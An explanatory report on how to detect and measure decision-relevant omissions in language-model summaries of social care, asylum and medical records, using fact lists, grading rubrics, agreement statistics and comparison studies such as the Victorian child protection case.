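# Detecting decision-relevant omissions when language models summarise records about vulnerable people

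## What an omission is and why it matters for vulnerable people

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and public services now use them to summarise records, meaning the source material about a person. A council may hold years of case notes on one family, or a hospital may have a chart that nobody has time to read in full. The model reduces the record to a page or two, which an official reads before deciding, for example, whether a child stays at home or how much care an old man gets. Any summary must leave out most of the record to be short, but this becomes a problem when a missing fact would have changed the decision.

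### How a model produces a summary

The software combines the record and an instruction, such as to summarise the notes for a care assessment, into one long input for the model, called the prompt. The model breaks the prompt into words and fragments of words. It calculates how probable each possible next fragment is, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) repeats a comparison made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, between this process and auto-complete on a phone. The comparison understates what current models do, since they often write out long working before they answer and developers have trained them on ratings of their answers. Even so, the procedure does not require a model to list the facts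 in the record and check that each is included, and the finished summary does not show where something was left out.

Many systems add further steps, and a fact can disappear at any of them. An ambient scribe (software that listens to a consultation or visit and drafts the note) must convert speech into text before summarising it. A system may also split a very long record into sections, summarise each one and then summarise the summaries, so any detail left out of a section's summary will also be missing from the final one.

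### Where the summaries go

The government is encouraging the use of AI to summarise social care records in England. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) lists summarising case notes and searching complex case histories among the uses of AI in children's and adult social care. According to the same announcement, an AI tool piloted at Swindon council cut the time social workers needed to write up a Care Act assessment from 4 hours to 1.5. An adult's support from the council depends on this assessment, but the announcement gives no figure for what the assessments left out.

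Transcription tools, many of which also draft the note, have spread widely. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the Christian policy charity CARE, reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found them in use for social care at 85 local authorities. It also reports that 98% of family doctors have access to one through a single digital platform, though not all of them may use it. *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*, by the profession's regulator, Social Work England, lists transcription software and support for case recording among the most common AI tools in the field. Judges often read what social workers write, and Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reported a warning that the tools are already affecting the integrity of written documents.

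Hospitals use models to draft discharge summaries, which tell the next doctor what happened during a patient's stay. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, has used models since April 2026 to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims, according to the written answer *Asylum* by the minister then responsible, Norris (2026). At the Disclosure and Barring Service, which keeps the British lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults, caseworkers now receive each referral with a model's summary of the evidence at the top. In *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, Illingworth (2026) reports a volume of 1,200 cases a month and found no published figure for accuracy.

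### Three ways a summary can mislead

In an invented example, a council has to decide how much home care to provide for an 83-year-old widow. The record of a home visit shows that she lives alone, that her daughter visits on Sundays, that she fell twice in March, and that she lay on the kitchen floor for six hours after the second fall.

An **omission** is a fact that the record establishes and the summary does not convey. For example, if a woman's record mentions her falls, the summary "She lives alone and her daughter visits on Sundays" may be accurate, but it omits the falls.

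**Added or altered content** is a statement in the summary that the record does not support, such as "Her daughter visits every day" when the record doesn't say so. People often call invented statements hallucinations, and they reach real files. CARE mentions reports of erroneous warnings of suicidal ideation in official records.

**Softening** keeps the fact in the summary but states it in weaker or vaguer words, such as "She has had some difficulty with mobility." Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether that sentence still conveys two falls and six hours on the floor. Anyone who counts omissions therefore has to decide in advance how much detail a fact can lose before it counts as missing.

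Most omissions are harmless. An omission is decision-relevant if the missing fact could change what a competent decision-maker would decide, or how urgently. This depends on the decision as much as on the fact. The widow's penicillin allergy matters a great deal to a surgeon but hardly at all to the council official counting hours of home care, so anyone grading a summary for omissions needs to know what its reader will use it for.

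### Why a missing fact is hard to find

A reviewer can look for false statements by taking each sentence of the summary and searching the record for what it describes. If the summary says that the daughter visits every day, the reviewer can search for "daughter" and find that she visits only on Sundays. The work is proportional to the length of the summary.

To find an omission, a reviewer has to go through the record fact by fact, checking whether the summary conveys each one and, if not, whether its absence matters. This is the reading that the summary was supposed to save. A reader who has only the summary is in a worse position. As Illingworth (2026) writes in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, "You cannot see an omission unless you already know what should be there", and a summary that leaves out a person's falls reads as fluently as one that includes them.

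References from each sentence of the summary to a page of the record make false statements quicker to check. They help less with omissions. At most they show that no sentence draws on pages 30 to 41, which might hold something important or might hold the interpreter's travel arrangements. (The summaries in the Home Office's asylum pilot had no references of this kind at all.)

Summaries are attractive because they save reading, but the less of the full record an official reads, the more dangerous a summary's omissions become. Norris, a minister, told Parliament that asylum decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that the summary is only an aid. If every official does this carefully every time, an omission does little harm. But when a hurried official does open the full record, the summary may still shape what they look for.

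### Why vulnerable people are more exposed

A bad summary can harm anyone, but people who depend on public services are exposed to bad summaries more often and have fewer ways to correct them. One reason for their greater exposure is the length of their records. Asylum interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). A child protection file contains court reports, case notes, case plans and risk assessments, often written by different people. A summary of a given length has to leave out a larger share of a longer record.

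In a long record, the detail that matters most may appear only once. A night carer writes a single line about a bruise, or an applicant mentions in answer to the fortieth question that the police came back for a brother. Routine matters appear in every entry, so a summary that favours what the record mentions most often will keep them and may omit the bruise or the police's return.

The reader also often doesn't know the person the summary describes. A family doctor who has known a patient for ten years may notice that the summary leaves out the patient's epilepsy, but a judge, a duty social worker or an asylum official usually has no such knowledge to check it against.

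The person whom the record describes does know what is missing, but seldom sees the summary. Illingworth points out that claimants in the British asylum system may correct the record of their interview but may not see the summary of it. Officials also do not tell claimants that a model has summarised their case, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), a briefing by the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group. Elsewhere the obstacle may be illness, language, fear of the authority that wrote the document, or age, since a toddler cannot object to a court report. Researchers also test whether summaries of otherwise identical records leave out more for some groups than for others, by changing only a personal attribute, such as gender, and comparing the summaries.

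### The basic measures

Four numbers recur in studies of omissions. The first is coverage, the share of listed facts that a summary conveys. Suppose a reviewer lists 20 facts from a record before reading the summary, then finds 17 of them in it. Coverage is 85%. But if the reviewer had graded four of the 20 as critical (decision-relevant under a written rubric) and the summary conveys only two of those, coverage of the critical facts is 50%. Overall coverage can hide such omissions because it weights every fact equally, so leaving out the six hours on the floor lowers it no more than leaving out the daughter's Sundays.

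The other three measures describe the checker, which can be a person or a program. Suppose a checker receives 100 summaries, 20 of which lack a critical fact.

| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A critical fact is missing | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| No critical fact is missing | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of summaries with an omission that the checker flags, which here is 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of summaries without an omission that it flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Neither rate means much alone, since a checker that flags every summary has a perfect detection rate. The share of warnings that are correct also depends on how common omissions are. If only 4 summaries in 100 lacked a critical fact, the same checker would catch 3 of them and raise about 10 false alarms, so most of its warnings would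 be wrong.

Both rates assume that somebody knows which summaries are defective. In practice that knowledge comes from human raters, and raters disagree. The usual measure of how well two of them agree is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The same table can show how well two raters agree, with one rater's verdicts in the rows and the other's in the columns. They agree on 15 + 72 = 87 of the 100 summaries, so observed agreement is 0.87. The first rater finds an omission in 20% of the summaries and the second in 23%. If they had assigned verdicts at random at those rates, they would both have found an omission in 0.20 × 0.23 of the cases and both found none in 0.80 × 0.77, so chance agreement is 0.662. Kappa is then (0.87 − 0.662) / (1 − 0.662), or about 0.62, where 1 is perfect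 agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction for chance matters when omissions are rare, because a second rater who reported no omissions without reading any of the summaries would still agree with the first on 80 of the 100, but kappa would be 0.

### The Victorian child protection case

The best-documented case of a language model distorting a document about a vulnerable person comes from the Australian state of Victoria, where the privacy regulator published its investigation in September 2024. A young child's parents had been charged in relation to sexual offences, though not against the child. Within days of hearing of the charges, the state's child protection service investigated and applied to the Children's Court, which made interim orders removing the child from the parents' care. To get a final order, the service then needed a child protection worker to write the court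 a report on the risks to the child, the child's needs and the parents' capacity to meet them.

The worker used ChatGPT to draft the report. One passage described how the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. A later passage presented the same doll as a strength of the family, as evidence that the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys" and were trying to nurture the child's development. The same paragraph called the sexual behaviour "alleged misconduct" and credited the adults with care and support in their parenting.

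The team manager reviewed and signed off the report, and it went to the court. About a week later, on the day of a further hearing, a lawyer for the department that runs the service read it and noticed unusual language and a doubtful risk assessment. The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the work look more professional, but claimed to have checked and modified the output. The department withdrew the report, submitted a replacement and notified the regulator.

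The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner found that the report had inaccurately described the parents' actions and the risks to the child, and downplayed the severity of the actual or potential harm. It also found that these flaws did not change the decisions of the child protection service or the court. The regulator concluded that the department had seriously breached the state's privacy principles, and ordered the department to prevent child protection staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools.

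Retellings of the case tend to overstate how certain it is how much of the distortion came from the model. Neither the department nor the regulator could see what the worker had typed into ChatGPT or what it returned, so nobody could compare the two. The regulator inferred the model's part from the worker's admission and from the doll passage, which it thought no human practitioner could reasonably have written. The department reviewed 796 other cases from the same work unit and found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100, none with the same potential effect on the assessment of risk. Its reviewers often could not tell whether faults came from the software or from poor practice.

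The case is also not a pure omission, because the document was a drafted report with its own analysis and it included what the father did with the doll. In the terms above, the "age-appropriate toys" are altered content and the "alleged misconduct" is softening. A reviewer who only ticked off facts would have marked the doll as present, so a reviewer checking for omissions has to look at how the text interprets a fact as well as whether it is there. The odd wording at least gave the lawyer a reason to be suspicious. If the draft had kept the reference to toys but dropped the earlier passage about the father and used the department's ordinary prose, the lawyer would have had much less to notice.

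## Listing the facts a decision depends on

The usual way to find omissions in a summary is to list the facts before anyone opens it, mark the important ones, and then check for them one at a time. A reviewer cannot rely on odd wording, like that of the Victorian report, to reveal an omission. Asking whether the summary has left out anything important doesn't help much either, because two careful reviewers would look for different things and neither could show afterwards what they had looked for.

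### Starting from the decision

Most decisions about vulnerable people have written criteria, which a reviewer can use to outline the list of facts. In England, *The Care and Support (Eligibility Criteria) Regulations 2015* set the test for whether an adult's needs qualify for council support. The needs must arise from, or relate to, a physical or mental impairment or illness. They must make the adult unable to achieve at least two of ten everyday outcomes, such as eating properly, keeping clean, dressing, using the home safely and maintaining relationships. This inability must also have, or be likely to have, a significant impact on the adult's well-being.

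An adult who can do something without help still counts as "unable" to do it if doing it causes significant pain, distress or anxiety, endangers anyone's health or safety, or takes significantly longer than normal. A summary might correctly state that a man dresses himself but omit that this takes him an hour and that he is in pain throughout, which are the facts that count towards his eligibility.

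The same approach works for other decisions. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, an asylum official has to decide whether an applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group, and whether the home country would protect them. The list would include who threatened the applicant, when and why, and what happened when they went to the police. For a discharge summary, the next doctor needs to know the diagnosis, which medicines changed, which test results are pending and who should act on them.

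*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) describes such an outline for patients admitted to hospital with heart failure. The outline, called a "summary bundle", is a template of the details that matter for treating the condition, such as earlier measurements of how well the heart pumps. The researchers used it to tell a model what to extract from the notes, but a reviewer could also use it to check a summary. Criteria and templates leave some questions open (the regulations do not define a "significant" impact), so someone who makes these decisions for a living should help to write the list.

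### One record from a council's test

Suppose a council wants to test a summarising tool before its officials use the summaries to decide on care. It runs the tool on 200 completed assessments and lists 30 facts for each, 6 of them critical. That gives 6,000 facts, of which 1,200 are critical. Real lists would vary in length, but equal ones keep the arithmetic simple. One of the invented records describes the widow from the earlier example, here called Mrs Calder.

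> Mrs Calder is 83 and has been a widow since 2019. She lives alone in a ground-floor flat, which she rents from a housing association. She has arthritis in her hands and knees, takes paracetamol for it and is allergic to penicillin. She fell twice in March. After the second fall she lay on the kitchen floor for six hours until a neighbour heard her. She bruised her hip but did not see a doctor. She now uses a stick indoors. She cannot get in or out of the bath without help, so she washes at the sink. She dresses herself, though buttons take her a while, and uses the toilet without help. She cannot lift a pan to cook a meal. Her daughter visits on Sundays, brings shopping and does the laundry. Mrs Calder stopped going to her lunch club in March and misses her friends there. She sleeps well. She said she was "managing fine". The flat was tidy. She has a cat and used to teach the piano.

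### Writing the list from the record alone

The person or model writing the list should see the record but not the summary. Someone who has just read a fluent summary of Mrs Calder's situation will tend to list what it contains, which will make the summary look complete. A summary or note written by a professional is also an unsafe source for the list, because it may omit facts too.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses lists of this kind to test whether language models notice omissions in notes of medical consultations. The team, which builds evaluation tools commercially, gave a model the transcript of each consultation but no note. The model had to write one fact per item, support each with a quotation of at most 25 words, and leave unclear anything that was unclear in the transcript.

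Three model calls then reviewed the list. One checked that the transcript supported every item, another looked for trivia and missing important facts, and the third looked for anything that could not have come from the transcript. The model could revise a faulty list once. If serious faults remained, the team generally discarded the list.

The rule of one fact per item prevents arguments later. If a single item reads "fell twice in March and lay on the floor for six hours", a reviewer cannot mark it properly when the summary mentions only the falls. The quotations let a second person check an item without rereading the whole record.

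Fox and colleagues tested this on 30 consultations they had written, each with a human-written list of its facts. In the 27 consultations whose extracted lists passed the audit, the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the human lists, or 99.4%. It also exposed 13 gaps in the 30 human lists, mostly relevant symptoms that the patient had denied and advice about when to seek further help.

Recordings of real clinicians talking to actors were harder. The audit at first rejected 19 of 57 lists, partly because the model had stated garbled speech as definite fact and padded the lists with small talk. After several corrections, including a rule that allowed the team to delete some disputed items, it rejected 4. All of these were single conversations. A child protection file written by many people over several years is a harder source, so the 99.4% may not apply to it.

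The model's lists were also much longer than the human ones, with 42.4 required facts per consultation compared with 24.1. Coverage figures from different lists are not comparable, because a summary that conveys 20 facts covers 83% of a list of 24 but 48% of a list of 42. Fox and colleagues dealt with the excess by separating contextual facts from core facts, without which a competent clinician would consider the note deficient. This left an average of 25 to 33 core facts, depending on the source of the consultations.

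Long records repeat the same facts, so the list-writer has to merge duplicates. Eight mentions of Mrs Calder's arthritis make one item with eight page references. Entries about separate events, such as two falls or ten bad nights, are not duplicates. Where needs fluctuate, the regulations require a council to look at a long enough period to establish the level of need accurately, so a merged item should keep the frequency, such as "was confused on 10 of the 14 nights". If two entries contradict each other, the list should keep both, with their dates and authors. It should also record who said what, so that "managing fine" appears as Mrs Calder's own statement and doesn't cancel the fact that she cannot lift a pan.

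As a last step, the reviewer can check the finished list against the criteria for outcomes with no facts under them. If there are any, the reviewer should go back to the record to look for relevant facts. Nothing in Mrs Calder's record, for example, shows whether she can still use a bus, which bears on the outcome about using local services. This is a gap in the assessment that the council may want to fix, but the summary has not omitted anything.

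### Grading the facts with a written rubric

The list now has to distinguish important details, such as the six hours on the floor, from less important ones, such as the cat. People and models can do this without a written standard, but their judgments differ. Fox and colleagues asked two models, successive generations from one developer, to grade the importance of the same 171 details without such a standard. The models gave the same grade 66% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement, so Cohen's kappa was only 0.18. One model also consistently gave higher grades than the other, marking as critical 37 of 52 details that the other marked as supporting.

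The team then wrote a rubric with three grades, examples of each and a fixed order of questions. Graders first mark a fact as critical if a competent family doctor, or the next clinician to read the note, would plausibly act differently if the error stood. A fact is also critical if losing it would create a hidden danger, as with a drug allergy, even if no one would act differently today. Any other fact is supporting if its loss would materially weaken the note as a record, and peripheral if not. Graders who cannot decide between two grades choose the lower one.

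With this rubric, two models agreed at a kappa of 0.66, up from 0.18. The rubric accounts for only part of this improvement, because the team also changed the models (the new pair came from different developers) and graded a different set of 683 items. When they returned to the harder design of the original comparison, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56, still a large improvement.

Models could agree with each other only because they make the same mistakes, so the judgement of clinicians matters more. One clinician with no other part in the study graded 12 findings under the rubric without seeing the existing grades, matching 9 and differing by one grade on the other 3. A physician on the team graded 20 other findings and matched 16. These samples are small, but they suggest that people and models can apply the same written standard in roughly the same way.

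The rubric also changed how severe the grades were. On 472 details graded both ways, one family of models rated 51% as critical without the rubric and 64% with it. A council that revises its rubric halfway through a test will therefore change its count of critical omissions even if the summaries stay the same.

A rubric written for one decision can be wrong for another. Fox and colleagues give "lives alone" as an example of a supporting fact when no immediate action depends on it, which is reasonable for a note about a sore throat. In Mrs Calder's case, it means nobody will find her when she falls, so the council needs to rewrite the opening question: if this fact were missing, would a competent official plausibly decide differently about her eligibility, the amount of care or how soon it should start? Six facts about Mrs Calder meet this test.

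| Critical fact | Why its absence could change the decision |
|---|---|
| She has arthritis in her hands and knees | Her needs must arise from an impairment or illness |
| She lives alone | Nobody can help her between visits |
| She fell twice in March | Repeated falls suggest that she cannot use her home safely |
| She lay on the kitchen floor for six hours | Another fall could leave her without help again, so the case is urgent |
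| She cannot get in or out of the bath without help | This bears on keeping clean |
| She cannot lift a pan to cook a meal | This bears on eating properly |

The council grades 16 facts as supporting: her age, the ground-floor flat, the bruised hip, not seeing a doctor, the stick, washing at the sink, dressing herself, the slow buttons, using the toilet without help, her daughter's visits, the shopping, the laundry, leaving the lunch club, missing her friends, her remark that she was managing fine, and the tidy flat. The remaining eight are peripheral: the year she was widowed, her landlord, the paracetamol, the penicillin allergy, the neighbour who heard her, her sleep, the cat, and the piano.

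Some of these grades are open to dispute. An official might consider the daughter's help critical because it reduces what the council has to provide. A list of only the facts in the applicant's favour would also miss errors that benefit the applicant. Where their graders disagreed, Fox and colleagues took the lower grade, which keeps the critical category small but can grade an important fact too low. A council might instead have a third person settle each disagreement. Either rule can work, as long as the council chooses it before looking at any summaries.

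### Measuring importance by its effect

A rubric grades each fact separately, but the effect of omitting one often depends on which others the summary includes. On the council's reading, Mrs Calder is unable to achieve three outcomes: eating properly, keeping clean and using her home safely. To qualify for support, she must be unable to achieve at least two. If the summary leaves out the pan, she still qualifies, but her care package may not include anyone to cook for her. If it leaves out both the pan and the bath, only one outcome appears unmet, so she gets no support.

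Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, tried to capture this kind of dependence in medicine. They worked with simulated conversations between doctors and patients, which models had summarised as the patient-history section of a medical note. Their method has six steps, and GPT-4, then a leading model, made the judgements.

1. List the facts in the conversation.
2. Compare the list with the summary and pick out the facts that are missing. The standard is strict, so a summary that reduces "severe pain" to "pain" has omitted the fact.
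3. From the whole conversation, draw up a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. It has at most ten entries.
4. Grade each fact by how much it matters to that list. A critical fact scores 1, an important one 0.5 and any other 0.1.
5. Group the facts that support or count against each condition, and within those groups put together facts that point to the same process in the body. A fact's uniqueness is 1 divided by the size of its group.
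6. Give each missing fact the larger of its importance and its uniqueness, and add up the results.

In symbols, the score of a summary is

Σ max(importance, uniqueness), summed over the omitted facts,

and a higher score is worse. Uniqueness handles the problem of dependence. If fever, chills and a headache all point to inflammation, each scores 1/3 for uniqueness, because a doctor who loses one can still work from the other two. A fact that is the only sign of a condition scores 1, even if the condition is unlikely and the fact seems trivial. The paper's example is a patient who ate iceberg lettuce, which matters if the doctor suspects a Listeria infection.

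One summary in the study described a 49-year-old woman who had been tired and dizzy for months. It left out her low haemoglobin (scored 1), which could well explain both symptoms. It also left out her slightly reduced heart function (0.5) and three facts scored 0.1 each: a trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers, and the absence of breathlessness. The omissions add up to 1.8, and the haemoglobin accounts for more than half of that.

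Three doctors reviewed 330 of GPT-4's judgements about individual facts. They agreed with it about whether a fact was missing 80% of the time, and about the fact's importance 89.3% of the time. The figure for importance is probably too high, because the doctors saw GPT-4's grade before choosing whether to change it, and people tend to stay close to an answer they are given.

MED-OMIT also does not measure the effect of omitting a fact. GPT-4 draws up one list of diagnoses from the full conversation and estimates how much each fact matters to that list, but it does not remove the fact and diagnose the patient again. Schumacher and colleagues mention comparing a diagnosis from the conversation with one from the summary, but the omission scores they report come from the weighted count.

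Diagnosis is a poor proxy for a decision about someone's welfare, because a diagnosis explains symptoms, whereas a care decision depends on what a person can't do, who helps them and what might happen when nobody is there. Mrs Calder's diagnosis of arthritis would be the same whether she lay on the floor for a minute or for six hours, and whether or not she lived alone. A method that weighs facts by their bearing on the diagnosis could therefore give those two facts, the most alarming in her record, a weight of 0.1 each.

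The treatment of repeated evidence does not transfer well either. Three signs of the same inflammation are partly redundant to a doctor, but when an asylum applicant, a cousin and a hospital letter all describe the same beating, their agreement is itself evidence that the applicant is telling the truth. Uniqueness would give each account a third of the weight, and a summary that kept only one of them would appear to have lost little.

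The council could keep the structure of MED-OMIT and replace the diagnoses with the ten outcomes in the regulations. It would list each fact under the outcomes it bears on, and a fact that was the only evidence for an outcome would score 1. The facts about Mrs Calder's bath and pan would both score highly. Living alone would still fit this scoring badly, because it makes several needs more serious without proving any of them, so the council would have to keep the rubric as well.

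### Using a model as the decision-maker

A more direct approach is to make the decision twice, once from the full text and once from the summary, and compare the results. *Decision-Focused Summarization* (2021) did this with a model that made a prediction from ten reviews. It rated summaries by how close the prediction from each came to the prediction from all ten reviews. Two general-purpose summarisers of the time did about as well as random selection. Systems have improved greatly since, but the result shows that a generally decent summary can still omit what a particular decision needs.

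The losses were smaller in *DistillNote* (2025), where a model predicted heart failure from clinical notes and from summaries 36% to 79% shorter. The AUROC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with heart failure above a random patient without it, was 0.939 with the full notes and 1.2% to 4.0% lower with the summaries.

Such tests are practical to run on thousands of records, but their results are averages over all the patients. An average loss of 1% could still mean that a few people's summaries omit the one fact their case depended on. Officials also may not react to a summary as a model does. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which summaries changed human readers' recommendations considerably, while those of four language models stayed much the same on average.

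### Deciding each case from the record and from the summary

The most convincing test therefore uses the people who make the decisions. The council could select 100 closed cases from its 200 assessments, so that nobody's care is at stake. For each case, one official would decide from the full record and another from the summary alone. No official should see both versions of a case, because they would remember the first. The council should assign the versions at random, since otherwise a strict official who happened to receive most of the summaries would make the tool look harmful.

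Suppose that 85 cases come out the same way. Of the other 15, officials decide 12 less favourably from the summary and 3 more favourably. If the summaries had no tendency in either direction, each changed case would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 15 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 3:

p = 2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ = 1,152 / 32,768 ≈ 0.035

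The four figures in brackets are the numbers of ways to get 0, 1, 2 and 3 heads in 15 tosses, and the doubling allows for an equally uneven split in the other direction. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance in about one test in 28, which is fairly good evidence that the summaries make decisions harsher.

The test measures only whether the changes went more in one direction than the other. Had the split been 8 to 7, p would be 1, although 15 people would still have received a different decision. Officials also disagree when they read the same file, so the council needs to give each full record to another official to find out how many changes to expect without any summary. If the two full-record decisions differ in 10 cases, 5 in each direction, then 15 changes is not many more than usual, and the main evidence against the summaries is the 12 to 3 split. If they differ in only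 2 cases, the summaries are clearly changing outcomes.

None of this yet shows that an omission changed the decision, because the summary might also have softened something or changed the order of the facts. To test for an omission, the council can put the missing fact back into the summary, in plain words, and ask an official who hasn't seen the case to decide. If the decision then matches the one made from the full record, the missing fact is the likely cause of the change.

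Some of the harsher decisions would be reversed even without the critical fact, because the council chose cases in which two officials disagreed, and a third may simply agree with the first. To estimate how many, the same summary can be tested with a peripheral fact restored instead, such as the cat. If 9 of the 12 harsher decisions are reversed when the critical fact is restored and 2 are reversed when the cat is restored, the critical facts probably account for about 7.

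This takes several officials' time for every case, so no council will do it routinely. It is useful partly as a check on the rubric. If restoring facts graded as critical rarely changes a decision, but restoring facts graded as supporting often does, the grades are wrong, and so is any count of critical omissions based on them.

### What published experiments have found

Gourabathina and colleagues came closest to this design. They had GPT-4 play both doctor and patient in a conversation based on each of 100 written patient descriptions, then summarise the patient's answers. For every version, three readers from a pool of 36 medical students decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed tests or other resources. No student saw two versions of the same case.

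Students recommended managing at home over 30% more often with the summaries than with the original descriptions, and recommended tests or other resources 20% less often. We would expect this if the summaries had left out details that made patients seem ill. Gourabathina and colleagues offer that as one of two explanations, but they did not test it by restoring any details.

Anything the simulated doctor failed to ask about was lost before the summary was written, so the summarising step may not be the main cause. The students also agreed poorly with one another. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was between 0.2 and 0.4 on the original descriptions and lower on the summaries. This much disagreement makes any single changed decision hard to trust, but it does not by itself explain why most of the changes went in one direction.

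Other evidence concerns softening and framing. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) asked 70 people to read either product reviews or models' summaries of them. Summary readers said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for readers of the original reviews. (The abstract describes this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points.) According to *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, UC San Diego's account of the work, the researchers chose examples in which the summary had drastically changed the framing, for instance from negative to positive. The result therefore measures how far readers follow such a change, not how much a typical summary misleads them. The sentiment changed in 26.5% of the summaries they tested, which came mostly from small or older models.

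The study by Verma and colleagues is evidence to the contrary. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about the history of each of eight patients with heart failure, using either the hospital record alone or the record and a model's summary. They got 88.1% right with the record alone and 86.7% with both, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.42). When they had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions, so the scores were not similar simply because physicians ignored it.

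This is encouraging, but the physicians answered questions about the history that the summary's template was designed to cover. The summary would have omitted a decisive fact outside the template, and the omission would not have lowered anyone's score. Eight physicians are also too few to rule out a small loss of accuracy.

The physicians could open the record whenever the summary seemed incomplete, as British asylum officials and council staff are supposed to. A council that relies on this safeguard should test it by adding a group of officials to the experiment who receive the summary with the full record attached, and logging how often they open it. If harsh decisions disappear in that group, the safeguard works. If they persist and few officials opened the record, the summary has in practice replaced it.

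## Measuring what human summaries leave out

Suppose the council checks its tool's summaries against the fact lists and finds that they convey 86% of the critical facts. To decide whether to use the tool, the council also needs to know how many of those facts social workers convey in their own summaries. If they convey 95%, using the tool would increase omissions, but if they convey 75%, it would reduce them, even though the tool still leaves out about one critical fact in seven.

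The council cannot take its figure for omissions in human summaries from a published study, because the count depends on how strictly the reviewers judge. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, had a model re-examine 1,295 suspected errors in notes by ambient scribes. Given the same evidence, the model confirmed 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. A fair comparison needs the same reviewers applying the same standard to both kinds of summary. The published research is still useful because it shows what people tend to leave out and how such comparisons go wrong.

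### What discharge summaries lack

In 2007 the physician Sunil Kripalani and colleagues reviewed 55 observational studies of how hospital doctors pass information to family doctors. Some of these studies counted the discharge summaries that lacked a standard item. The ranges below show how the results varied between studies.

| Item | Share of discharge summaries without it |
|---|---|
| Counselling given to the patient or family | 90–92% |
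| Tests with results still pending | 65% |
| Diagnostic test results | 33–63% |
| Plans for follow-up | 2–43% |
| Medications at discharge | 2–40% |
| Treatment or course of the stay | 7–22% |

Discharge summaries usually describe the treatment, and their largest gaps concern what the patient was told and what remains to be done. A pending test is easy to leave out because the doctor has no result to report when writing the summary, yet somebody has to act when the result arrives. In another study, doctors were unaware of 62% of the results pending at discharge.

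These counts may include gaps in the record itself, where nobody counselled the family or nobody wrote it down. They can also miss omissions, since a medication list counts as present even if it lacks the patient's blood thinner. The studies are also old, since the search ended in November 2006, and hospital software now fills in some of these items automatically.

Kripalani told Today's Hospitalist, in *The wrong stuff*, that many of the hospitals had no structured process for these documents, and that without a template "important information can be left out inadvertently". If a council compared a tool that follows a template with social workers who have none, some of the difference it measured would come from the template.

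The summary was available at the first appointment after discharge in only 12% to 34% of cases. Even a complete summary is no use if it arrives after the decision, so the council should record how long each summary takes as well as what it contains.

### What the next doctor notices

Another way to measure missing information is to ask the person who needed it. Smith and colleagues (2005), in *Missing clinical information during primary care visits*, surveyed 253 clinicians at 32 clinics in a Colorado network about 1,614 visits. The clinicians reported important information missing at 13.6% of visits, most often laboratory results (6.1% of all visits) and letters or dictated notes (5.4%). They thought 44% of these gaps were at least somewhat likely to harm the patient.

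The survey counted only information that the clinicians knew existed, according to eWeek, and excluded anything found before the visit ended. The true figure is probably higher than 13.6%, because a doctor who doesn't know a test was done cannot report its result as missing. The survey also counted information that was missing for any reason, including a lost letter, so the 13.6% does not measure how often summaries omit information.

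After adjustment for other differences, the odds of missing information were 1.78 times as high for recent immigrants as for other patients, and 2.78 times as high for people with more than five medical problems as for people with none. Odds ratios exaggerate differences in probability. If information were missing at 13.6% of other patients' visits, for example, it would be missing at about 22% of recent immigrants' visits. The survey does not explain why recent immigrants were more affected, though records held abroad may be part of the reason.

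### Handoffs between shifts

Hospital doctors also summarise their patients for the colleague who takes over at the end of a shift. An average patient goes through 15 of these handoffs, or sign-outs, in a five-day stay, according to *Physician inpatient handoffs* (Allen-Dicker, Kerwin and colleagues, 2024), a review of 42 studies. The review cites a randomised trial from 1996 in which doctors rated 14.9% of ordinary sign-outs as poor, compared with 5.8% when their colleagues filled in a standard card. It also reports that another hospital had 2.47 medical errors per 100 patient-days from handoff mistakes before it introduced an electronic tool, and 0.95 afterwards.

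The best-known attempt to improve handoffs is I-PASS, a mnemonic for what they should contain: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014) introduced it on children's wards at nine hospitals, along with training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign. They measured errors for six months before and six months after, at the same time of year.

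Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. All nine items the researchers looked for in written handoffs appeared more often, and spoken handoffs took about as long as before (2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4).

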